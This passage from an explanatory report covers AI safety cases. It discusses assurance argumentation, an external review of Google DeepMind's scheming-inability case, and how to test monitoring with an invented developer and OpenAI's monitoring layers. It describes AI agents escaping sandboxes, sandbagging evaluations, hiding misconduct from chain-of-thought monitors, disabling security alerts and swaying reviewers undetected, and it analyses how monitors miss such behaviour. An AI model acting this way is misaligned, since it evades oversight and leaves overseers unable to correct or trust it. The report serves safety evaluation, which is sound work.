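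Eliminative argumentation also changes the author's task. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to record every doubt and to argue that their system is unsafe. Their tendency to look for support for their position then helps them find problems. A company's account of its own practice is weak evidence that the approach finds more faults, but the change takes little effort to try.

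In a safety case, evidence usually supports claims, and those claims support a larger one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps this form but requires that, as far as possible, the smaller claims guarantee the larger one instead of merely suggesting it. Suppose someone argues that a testing process is sound because the testers followed the procedure, judged the results correctly and tested the right software. This follows only if nothing else could spoil the tests. They have to write that down as an additional claim, called a side claim, and support it with evidence, so that a reviewer has a specific statement to attack.

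Evidence must also help distinguish the claim from its opposite. For example, "the system passed 1,000 tests" could be true of a very unreliable system if its testers ignored the failures. Such a system would be much less likely to pass 1,000 tests in a row.

One way to express this is a measure that Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed. Let P(e|c) be the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e|¬c) the probability of seeing it if c is false. The weight of the evidence is then

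(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)).

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In March, the older model failed to escape from Larkfield's sandbox. If the sandbox can hold the current agent, that failure was certain, so P(e|c) is 1. If the current agent can get out, the older one would still probably have failed, perhaps with probability 0.8. The weight is therefore (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. For the two-week trial with the current model, P(e|¬c) might be only 0.1, which gives (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on them. The benefit comes from asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

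Under Assurance 2.0, a case is finished only when its author has dealt with every known doubt and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts are allowed if someone has examined them and consciously decided to accept them. Nobody can prove that the search found every doubt, so in practice the standard depends on how thoroughly people looked.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to keep track of the search. In their software, an open defeater makes the claim it points to count as unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. A defeater can also attack the answer to another defeater, as when Larkfield's reviewer questioned the settings log. Such a defeater has to raise a new concern, because going back and forth between "it has changed" and "no, it hasn't"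 achieves nothing. Refuted defeaters stay in the file for later reviewers who have the same worry. The software also supports eliminative arguments, so a team can combine the two methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case's claim is false. This is easier than writing the safety case, since one strong defeater is enough. By 2020 they had used the ideas with "some success" in training engineers and managers, and they still planned to evaluate counter-cases. There is no good evidence that either method prevents accidents.

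### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025, has since been challenged in this way. Its top-level claim, supported by a two-part argument, was that the model could not cause severe harm in internal use even if it was misaligned.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
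2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Google DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Stealth here means the model's ability to act against its overseers' wishes without getting caught. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings, uses them to get something done, and looks for more. The model did poorly on the tests, and Google DeepMind argued from this that it lacked both abilities.

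If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. The argument also holds if the model lacks only one of the two abilities, so the developer has some protection if one set of tests is misleading.

The high threshold for stealth depends on another claim, that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The idea is that a company's ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging it, so an AI under similar supervision would have to be as good at hiding as those employees to sabotage the company.

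### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports on a review that took six people about four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid being influenced by the group. These notes contained many of the main problems. Two reviewers then went through the argument element by element, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's findings. Their list has 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The team also checked cited sources, weighed the test results and looked for counterexamples.

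Some of the defeaters are objections to the claim that a model needs both situational awareness and the ability to hide in order to do harm. A model with no situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions or tools supply the information it lacks. A model that can't hide could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do damage openly while they approve of what it is doing. The reviewers propose requiring evidence that the model lacks both abilities. That would be a much stronger claim, and the developer would no longer have two independent ways to make its case.

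The reviewers also found that the sources did not fully support the safety case. Google DeepMind cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. One of its two main sources, by Ngo and colleagues, explains why such awareness matters for deception, but it also describes alignment failures that do not require it.

The claim about human oversight had the weakest support. Google DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study in the paper, only a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees has worked in the past. They concluded that the claim rested on an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies will watch AI at least as closely as people, and if AI is similar enough to people for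 the same oversight to work. The paper established none of these, and its own list of defeaters gave reasons to doubt the last two. The RobotCorp team withdrew the same assumption from its argument.

### What accidents show about sabotage

The reviewers challenged the claim with two well-known accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the estimated losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the article they cite has "up to £2.3bn", an upper estimate. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

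Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so strictly speaking it isn't a counterexample. If the estimate is roughly right, the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to the claim as Google DeepMind worded it, because that wording covers anything people do under ordinary oversight, including mistakes.

Accidents show that ordinary checks can let through a single change with enormous consequences, though it is less clear what they show about a model that is trying to do damage. A saboteur could submit the same change and pass it off as a mistake, which would take access and some technical knowledge but not exceptional stealth. The reviewers are right that this makes the high threshold look doubtful.

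But we can't infer from the accidents how often a saboteur would succeed. Companies make vast numbers of changes, and only the few that go badly wrong become famous. A saboteur has to find a change that is destructive but looks innocent, and may be noticed while searching, for example by opening files unrelated to its task. Someone who makes an honest mistake leaves no such warning signs. Oversight designed to detect bad intentions could therefore stop a larger share of sabotage attempts than of honest mistakes.

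The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader concealed huge unauthorised trades. That case is closer to scheming, because the trader deliberately deceived the people overseeing him.

Google DeepMind could respond to the counterexamples by narrowing the top-level claim to harm caused by scheming, as the reviewers recommend. The accidents would then matter much less, but the company would still need direct evidence that its oversight catches sabotage. It could get this evidence by, for instance, planting harmful changes and counting how many get through.

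### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, each against something the argument relied on heavily. These are more modest than the counter-cases Bloomfield and Rushby describe, because the reviewers argued only that the safety case had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The first set of objections concerns the evaluations. A model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test, and Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Most of the awareness tests checked nearly the same skill. They also measured only behaviour, so they could not distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it. The reviewers add that safety-critical industries typically demand failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ for systems that could cause severe harm, and that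 no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from outside. This last objection is perhaps too strong to be useful against one particular case, since it would defeat any AI safety case that relied on such tests alone. The others point to specific work that Google DeepMind could do.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google DeepMind had not said who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. An AI can produce more than people have time to read, and thousands of copies of one model can share the same fault. Reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. Some of the evidence came from Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. These results weaken a case that relies on people to notice what a model is doing.

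The third counter-case argues that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. The reviewers describe four ways in which such a case can fail:

- The developer updates the model after testing it, so the results describe an older version.
- The testing software has faults, or the model has tampered with it.
- Nobody has the authority to stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead.
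- Staff lack the training or the safety culture to notice weak evidence.

As an example of the last problem, the reviewers point out that Google DeepMind's paper described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and advised caution about its human baselines. They think a proper check of the staff's competence would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results. But the quotations show that the staff had noticed the weaknesses and told readers about them.

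### Google DeepMind's side

The reviewers praise the case for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. Google DeepMind set out its argument as a diagram, described its tests in detail and made them public, and listed reasons why the argument might be wrong. That openness made the review possible, since a vaguer case would have given the reviewers much less to criticise. They acknowledge that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing.

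The case may also have been exploratory research. The company's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, but the model card released with Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is a reasonable way to find out whether it could support one. It would be unfair to conclude that the company relied on a bad argument to release the model.

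The review was a single round with little contact, so Google DeepMind may have had answers that the reviewers never saw. For example, a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its internal oversight. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. METR has had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing its reports.

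Still, listing a defeater does not resolve it. Google DeepMind said that its own defeaters were important but that the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the ten defeaters that Google DeepMind listed but did not resolve would make the case incomplete, even without the ten that the reviewers added.

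### What AI could take from older safety engineering

Some of these problems go beyond one company. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers tend to wait until the model exists, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous ability. Aircraft engineers consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, though they also test it, for instance by simulating collisions with birds.

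Feakins and his co-authors want the developer to start the safety case before training and maintain it until the model is retired. The developer would first list the hazards and try to eliminate each one or, where that is impossible, make the harm less likely or less severe. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. The developer would track all of this in a hazard log.

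In one sketch of how this might work, a model knows how to make chemical or biological weapons. The knowledge comes from training data so vast that the developer cannot remove all the dangerous material, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. That does not always work, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that side effect.

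Their criticism of how AI researchers diagram arguments is also useful to reviewers. One published template connects evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that missing step, so it is hard to find if nobody has written the step down. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case made the same complaint about its diagram.

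Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a company produces a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has criticised AI safety cases for similar reasons and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer to Greenblatt only if developers write their cases that way.

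The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, while an engineer can usually predict what a thicker turbine blade will do. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine, and the developer has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, and that AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Their example of a safety argument is illustrative and wasn't made for a real system.

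They also recommend the British principle that a company should make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest this partly to address a problem in ordinary risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, the severity seems infinite, and even a tiny probability makes the risk unacceptable. But the principle doesn't seem to solve this, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Someone would still have to decide how much risk of that kind is tolerable, and Feakins and colleagues would leave that decision to the people affected, including regulators, users and the developer.

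## Testing the monitoring

Larkfield, the invented developer, can claim only that its coding agent is very unlikely to escape from the sandbox in a single session, so its case for the full three months depends heavily on the monitor. Monitoring protects people only if four things go right, and Larkfield can test each separately.

| Step | What has to happen | Larkfield's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor reads the activity in which the incident occurs | 90% |
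| Recall | The monitor flags the incident, if it reads the activity | 95% |
| Triage | The responder recognises the alert as serious | 90% |
| Timely response | The responder stops the agent within 20 minutes | 80% |

Out of 1,000 incidents, the monitor would read 900 and flag 855. The responder would recognise about 770 of those and stop about 616 in time. The overall share of incidents stopped is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 62%. Nearly four incidents in ten would go ahead, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

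The calculation also shows that improving the response would help more than improving the monitor. A monitor with perfect recall would raise the total only to 65%, while a responder who stopped 95% of recognised incidents in time would raise it to 73%. This improvement might only require a second person on the night shift.

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one applies to the incidents that got through the step before. If Larkfield tested its responder on alerts about blatant incidents, the responder may dismiss more of the alerts about subtler ones, which may be less convincing. Larkfield can check this by staging whole incidents, from the agent's action to someone pressing the stop button. If the staff stop 22 out of 50, or 44%, the product of the separate figures is probably too high, since that result is consistent with a true share between about 31% and 58%.

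The protection that 62% gives depends on how often incidents happen. If the chance of a serious escape over the three months is 2%, then with monitoring there is about a 0.8% chance of an escape that nobody stops in time. Larkfield has to support the 2% with other evidence, because tests of the monitor can't measure how often the agent will escape.

### Coverage

Larkfield stated in its dependency register that the monitor read every session. To check this, the company needs an independent count of the agent's activity, because the monitor's log omits any activity the monitor never received. The servers that run the model keep such a count for billing. In one week they recorded 10,000 tasks, and the monitor's log contained 9,000 of them. Most of the missing tasks were scheduled overnight jobs, which another team had set up after Larkfield installed the monitor.

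The calculation should use the share of incidents the monitor reads, but the 90% is the share of tasks it reads. The two are equal only if incidents are as likely in the tasks the monitor reads as in the others. Overnight jobs may be riskier because no engineer is watching. If half of all incidents happened in those jobs, the monitor would read only 50% of incidents, and Larkfield would stop about 34% instead of 62%. OpenAI had a similar gap in July, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

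Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate counts only agents whose models were at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The range is wide even though the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports from the same review that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

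These figures describe the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, and by late October the researchers had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI now claims much broader coverage. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers all internal Codex traffic, along with every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For somewhat weaker models, it covers most workloads. In November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. METR and Redwood's review did not assess the expanded system, so these coverage claims come from OpenAI alone. A reviewer could ask OpenAI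 to compare the monitor's log with an independent count, as Larkfield did.

### Recall and rare misses

Larkfield measured recall by staging 200 incidents, and the monitor flagged 190 of them, or 95%. With 200 tests, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

Suppose the monitoring team then fixes whatever caused the ten misses and stages 60 new incidents, and the monitor flags all 60. A monitor that misses one incident in 50 would still flag all 60 about 30% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the monitor no longer misses anything.

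The number of tests determines how low a miss rate Larkfield can claim. If the monitor misses a share p of incidents, the probability that it misses none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Larkfield looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, because a monitor with a higher miss rate would have been even less likely to get through the tests without a miss. The solution is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

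which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 60 tests it gives about 5%. Larkfield can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%.

| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single miss raises the requirement. To support a bound of 0.1% after one miss, Larkfield would need about 4,700 tests in total.

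The 95% confidence level means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, a test series of this length would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular monitor is good enough, which would also depend on what Larkfield knew about the monitor before the tests.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A team that needs 3,000 incidents might write 30 and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the monitor treats all versions of an incident alike, the team has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many distinct incidents there were, as well as how many tests.

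The tests must also be representative, which is harder to achieve. Larkfield's engineers can stage only the incidents they think of, and the bound doesn't cover other kinds. The bound also applies only to the average across the staged incidents. If a misaligned model tried to hide its actions, it would not pick them at random from the engineers' list, so the monitor might miss a far larger share of them than average.

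For that reason, developers also need people to attack the monitor. In March 2026, after a three-week exercise at Anthropic, a researcher from METR concluded that the company's internal monitoring would very likely catch some, but not all, attacks by a highly misaligned model. The researcher also judged that none of the weaknesses found severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report.

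OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but it did not publish detection rates when it described the system in October, Diario TI notes. It reported that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models. Some of the difference arose because OpenAI had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. The same problem can affect Larkfield's figure. If the monitoring team adjusts the monitor until it flags the 200 staged incidents, its score on them will be too high, so the team has to set some incidents aside for the final test.

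### Sampling what the monitor let through

Larkfield can also learn about recall from real activity. Each month it takes a random 5% of the tasks that the monitor read and did not flag. A more capable model studies each of these tasks at length, and an engineer checks anything it finds. Doing this for all of the agent's work would be too expensive, but 5% is only about 1,800 tasks.

In one month the stronger check finds four cases in which the agent went beyond its permissions. The sample was one-twentieth of the unflagged tasks, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 4 × 20, or 80, such cases. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 22 to 205.

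The monitor flagged 320 real cases in the same month. If it missed 80, its recall was 320 out of 400, or 80%, with a plausible range from 61% to 94%. That is lower than the 95% from the staged incidents, perhaps because real cases are less obvious. At 80% recall, Larkfield would stop about 52% of incidents overall. Most cases in the sample were minor, though, and the monitor may do better or worse on serious ones.

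A larger sample would narrow the interval. If Larkfield checked 20% of the unflagged tasks and found 16 bad cases, the best estimate would still be 80, but the interval would be about 46 to 130.

Even when the stronger check finds nothing, the monitor may have missed many cases. With a 5% sample, there could be up to about 60 misses even if none turn up in the sample. The true number could be higher, because the stronger check also overlooks things. An author who reports a clean sample should therefore include this upper limit and test the stronger check on staged incidents too.

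The sample is useful for measuring how well the monitor works, but it's a poor backup. If the monitor misses one disastrous task, there is a 95% chance that the task won't be in the sample. Even if it is, the stronger check may happen long after the damage is done.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses a random sample of this kind in the monitoring system it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. The system has four layers. The early layers use little computing power to screen a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. NDTV Profit describes the layers in some detail.

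| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms. |
| 1: model-based reviewer | An AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. |
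| 2: investigative agent | An agent reconstructs what happened from the wider record. It can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, an investigator compares the agent's record with network logs, other system data and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. |

OpenAI separates two kinds of investigation. Security investigators look for events that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

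The Layer 1 reviewer receives a 5% sample of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes this sample because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

The 5% sample does not cover reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models or internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. This is stricter, since the reviewer looks at this activity whether or not a probe would have flagged it. But these workloads include some of the riskiest, and the first possible failure in them is a miss by the reviewer, which the 5% sample can't reveal. To estimate these misses, OpenAI would have to send a random sample of what the reviewer cleared to something stronger, such as the Layer 2 investigator. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks, and these could provide the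 estimate if the company published how it selects the traffic and how many misses it finds.

### From alert to response

Once the monitor has flagged an incident, the alert has to reach someone who takes it seriously. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, took this to include notifications from the monitoring, and disabled security alerts. Alerts can therefore go missing even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Larkfield can look for such faults by sending a harmless test alert along the whole route every day and checking that the responder receives it.

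The responder also has to tell serious alerts from false ones. Larkfield's monitor wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless tasks it reads, which amounts to about 90 false alarms a week.

The head of safety could lower the alert threshold to catch more incidents. Suppose the change raised recall from 95% to 99% but also raised the false alarm rate to 5%, or about 450 a week. If the responder then recognised only 80% of the serious alerts instead of 90%, Larkfield would stop 57% of incidents instead of 62%. A team that measured only recall would report the change as an improvement. Larkfield therefore has to repeat the triage test whenever it changes the threshold.

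False alarms also prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all workloads, Diario TI reports. Alerts from training its most advanced models can wake a responder at any hour. For other work, urgent alerts go out only during business hours, and for internal Codex traffic they are switched off. So even if OpenAI monitors all Codex traffic, staff may be unable to stop an incident quickly. A 40-hour working week covers only about 24% of the hours in a week, so a safety case that relies on people to respond should state when they are available.

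Where urgent alerts are on, they typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit. Some critical alerts automatically pause the work while people investigate. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would make the response depend less on whether someone is awake.

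A safety case needs the share of alerts that arrive before a deadline, so "typically" isn't precise enough. An average can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how often the response comes too late. Larkfield's responder might take five minutes on most alerts but three hours on the one that arrives at 4 a.m.

The delay before an alert is sent also matters. OpenAI is moving towards having the reviewer check activity at least every 30 minutes for advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic. If a harmful action came just after one check and the alert took another 15 minutes to reach someone, the agent would have 45 minutes before anyone heard about it. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the breach came more than a day after the escape, but too late at Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

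The deadline therefore has to depend on how quickly each route leads to harm. Larkfield's 20 minutes may be reasonable for an escape from the sandbox, if the agent needs longer than that to do serious harm. It is too long for harmful code, which goes live after ten minutes, so Larkfield can't use the 62% figure for that route. It would have to measure what share of incidents the responder stops within ten minutes.

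### Replaying a known incident

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services.

A replay is a sensible test to run early, because a monitor that still missed the incident would be inadequate. This replay gives good evidence that the current monitors can quickly recognise the recorded behaviour. OpenAI can also repeat it whenever it changes the monitors, to check that they haven't lost that ability.

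The replay is much weaker evidence about future incidents. Statistically, it is one test without a miss, and for n = 1 the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate. The large number of agents doesn't help much, because they were working in the same evaluation and sharing information. OpenAI also expanded the monitors partly in response to the incident, so it can't count as a new case the way an unexpected incident would. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

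A replay also leaves out most of the monitoring process. In July the monitors weren't running on the evaluation, so the replay had to assume that they were. Nor could it show what the staff would have done with the alert, and when they received one in June, they decided to let the evaluation continue.

The September alert, raised when a model reached the internet during training, is better evidence on these points. A person was reviewing it within about 18 minutes, while the run was still going, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models. All four steps worked in a real incident, but the incident happened in the kind of training for which OpenAI now keeps urgent alerts on at all hours. It is therefore weak evidence of how the company would respond to a Codex agent at night.

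More incidents of this kind would gradually improve the evidence, but serious ones are rare. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to detect. For example, if a failure happens on average once in 100,000 tasks, Larkfield would expect to wait about ten weeks to see it. A month without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

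### Monitoring that depends on readable reasoning

The Layer 1 reviewer reads the agent's chain of thought along with its actions, so the reviewer's recall depends partly on whether that reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention in its reasoning.

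In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. It said that if future models showed similar declines, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitoring (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI also said, according to Diario TI, that advanced models such as Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports a further decline in some tests.

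OpenAI's statement is a forecast about future models and doesn't imply that the current monitors are useless. Those monitors check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, and an attempt to reach a forbidden server looks suspicious whatever the reasoning contains. OpenAI is investigating methods that don't need readable reasoning, including ones based on the model's internal activity. Its Layer 0 probes already work this way, but they don't cover the most advanced training runs or internal Codex traffic. For that work, a decline in monitorability would affect the first layer of monitoring.

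According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is to assess from inside OpenAI whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. This may provide third-party evidence.

Larkfield can measure how much its monitor relies on readable reasoning. It runs the 200 staged incidents through the monitor again with the agent's reasoning removed, leaving only the actions. If the monitor now flags 120 incidents instead of 190, recall falls from 95% to 60%, and the share of incidents that Larkfield would stop falls from 62% to 39%. Both figures could be lower still if the reasoning were misleading rather than missing.

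Readable reasoning should have its own row in the dependency register, because the 95% figure holds only while the agent's reasoning stays informative. The June test used records from Larkfield's previous model, so the team has to repeat it with records from the current one.

Training can also make a model harder to monitor. A model that earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while their reasoning concealed it. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data, so that the model gains nothing by hiding misconduct.

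If the monitor's alerts fall by half during training, the model may be behaving better, or it may have become harder to read. The reviewer should ask whether anyone used the alerts to set rewards or select training data. If so, the fall is poor evidence of better behaviour, and Larkfield would need to test the model with a check that played no part in its training.

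## Testing the evaluations

Larkfield's evidence for its sandbox includes the skill test, which an outside evaluator ran over three days in August. The evaluator took 40 programs similar to the sandbox software, planted one flaw in each, and asked the agent to find and exploit it. The agent succeeded on two programs, and an ordinary scanner would catch the flaws in both. The evaluator concluded that the agent could not find unknown flaws in the sandbox.

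A reviewer should ask three questions about any such result.

1. Does the test measure the ability or behaviour that the claim is about?
2. Is the score right?
3. Does the result carry over to real use?

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses two terms from measurement research, "construct validity" for whether a test measures the intended property and "ecological validity" for whether the test setting is close enough to real use. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, reports that it agreed in November to spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

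The third question is often the hardest to answer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the test's settings. Larkfield's evaluator gave the agent a few hours on each program, but in real use the agent works in sessions of up to a week and keeps notes.

### Weighing Google DeepMind's tests

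Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked these three questions about its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model's poor results showed it lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rates how strongly the evidence supports each step of that argument, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

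| Step in the argument | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depended on the claim in the last row, but the reviewers found moderate support only for narrower claims, such as that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed.

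Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support for Google DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, remove the traces and avoid detection afterwards. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would not notice it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A third test required long-term strategy, so the model could have failed it through bad planning. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim.

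In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation could still fail by giving up early or using its tools badly. Most of the tests also lasted a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many tasks.

To reach these ratings, the reviewers compared the same two probabilities as Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure does: that of the evidence if the claim is true, and if it is false. The likelihood ratio divides the first by the second:

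LR = P(e|c) / P(e|¬c).

Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident in each of two claims about stealth, and then learns that the model failed the tests. The probabilities below are invented.

| Claim | Chance of failing if the claim is true | Chance of failing if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
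| The model can't do tasks like these | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| The model lacks the stealth to cause severe harm in real use | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but it supports the second claim less, because a model that is dangerous in real use could easily fail these tests. For example, the model might depend on tools or stored notes that the tests did not provide.

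The reviewers chose not to publish numbers like these, partly because the probabilities are so subjective. The tests also overlap. If each of the 11 awareness tests had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and all were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹¹, or about 86, and a reviewer who started at 50% would end up 99% confident. But the reviewers thought there were only about three distinct tests, and three independent tests would give a ratio of about 3.4 and a confidence of 77%. More precise arithmetic also would not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to real use.

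Those are good reasons to avoid a single figure, although a word such as "moderate" hides the same guesses. The two people who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the numbers directly useful. An author could get the same benefit by writing down, for each test, how a dangerous model might produce the same result.

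### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If an evaluator does this badly, the model looks less capable than it is. That is dangerous when a safety case depends on the model being unable to do something.

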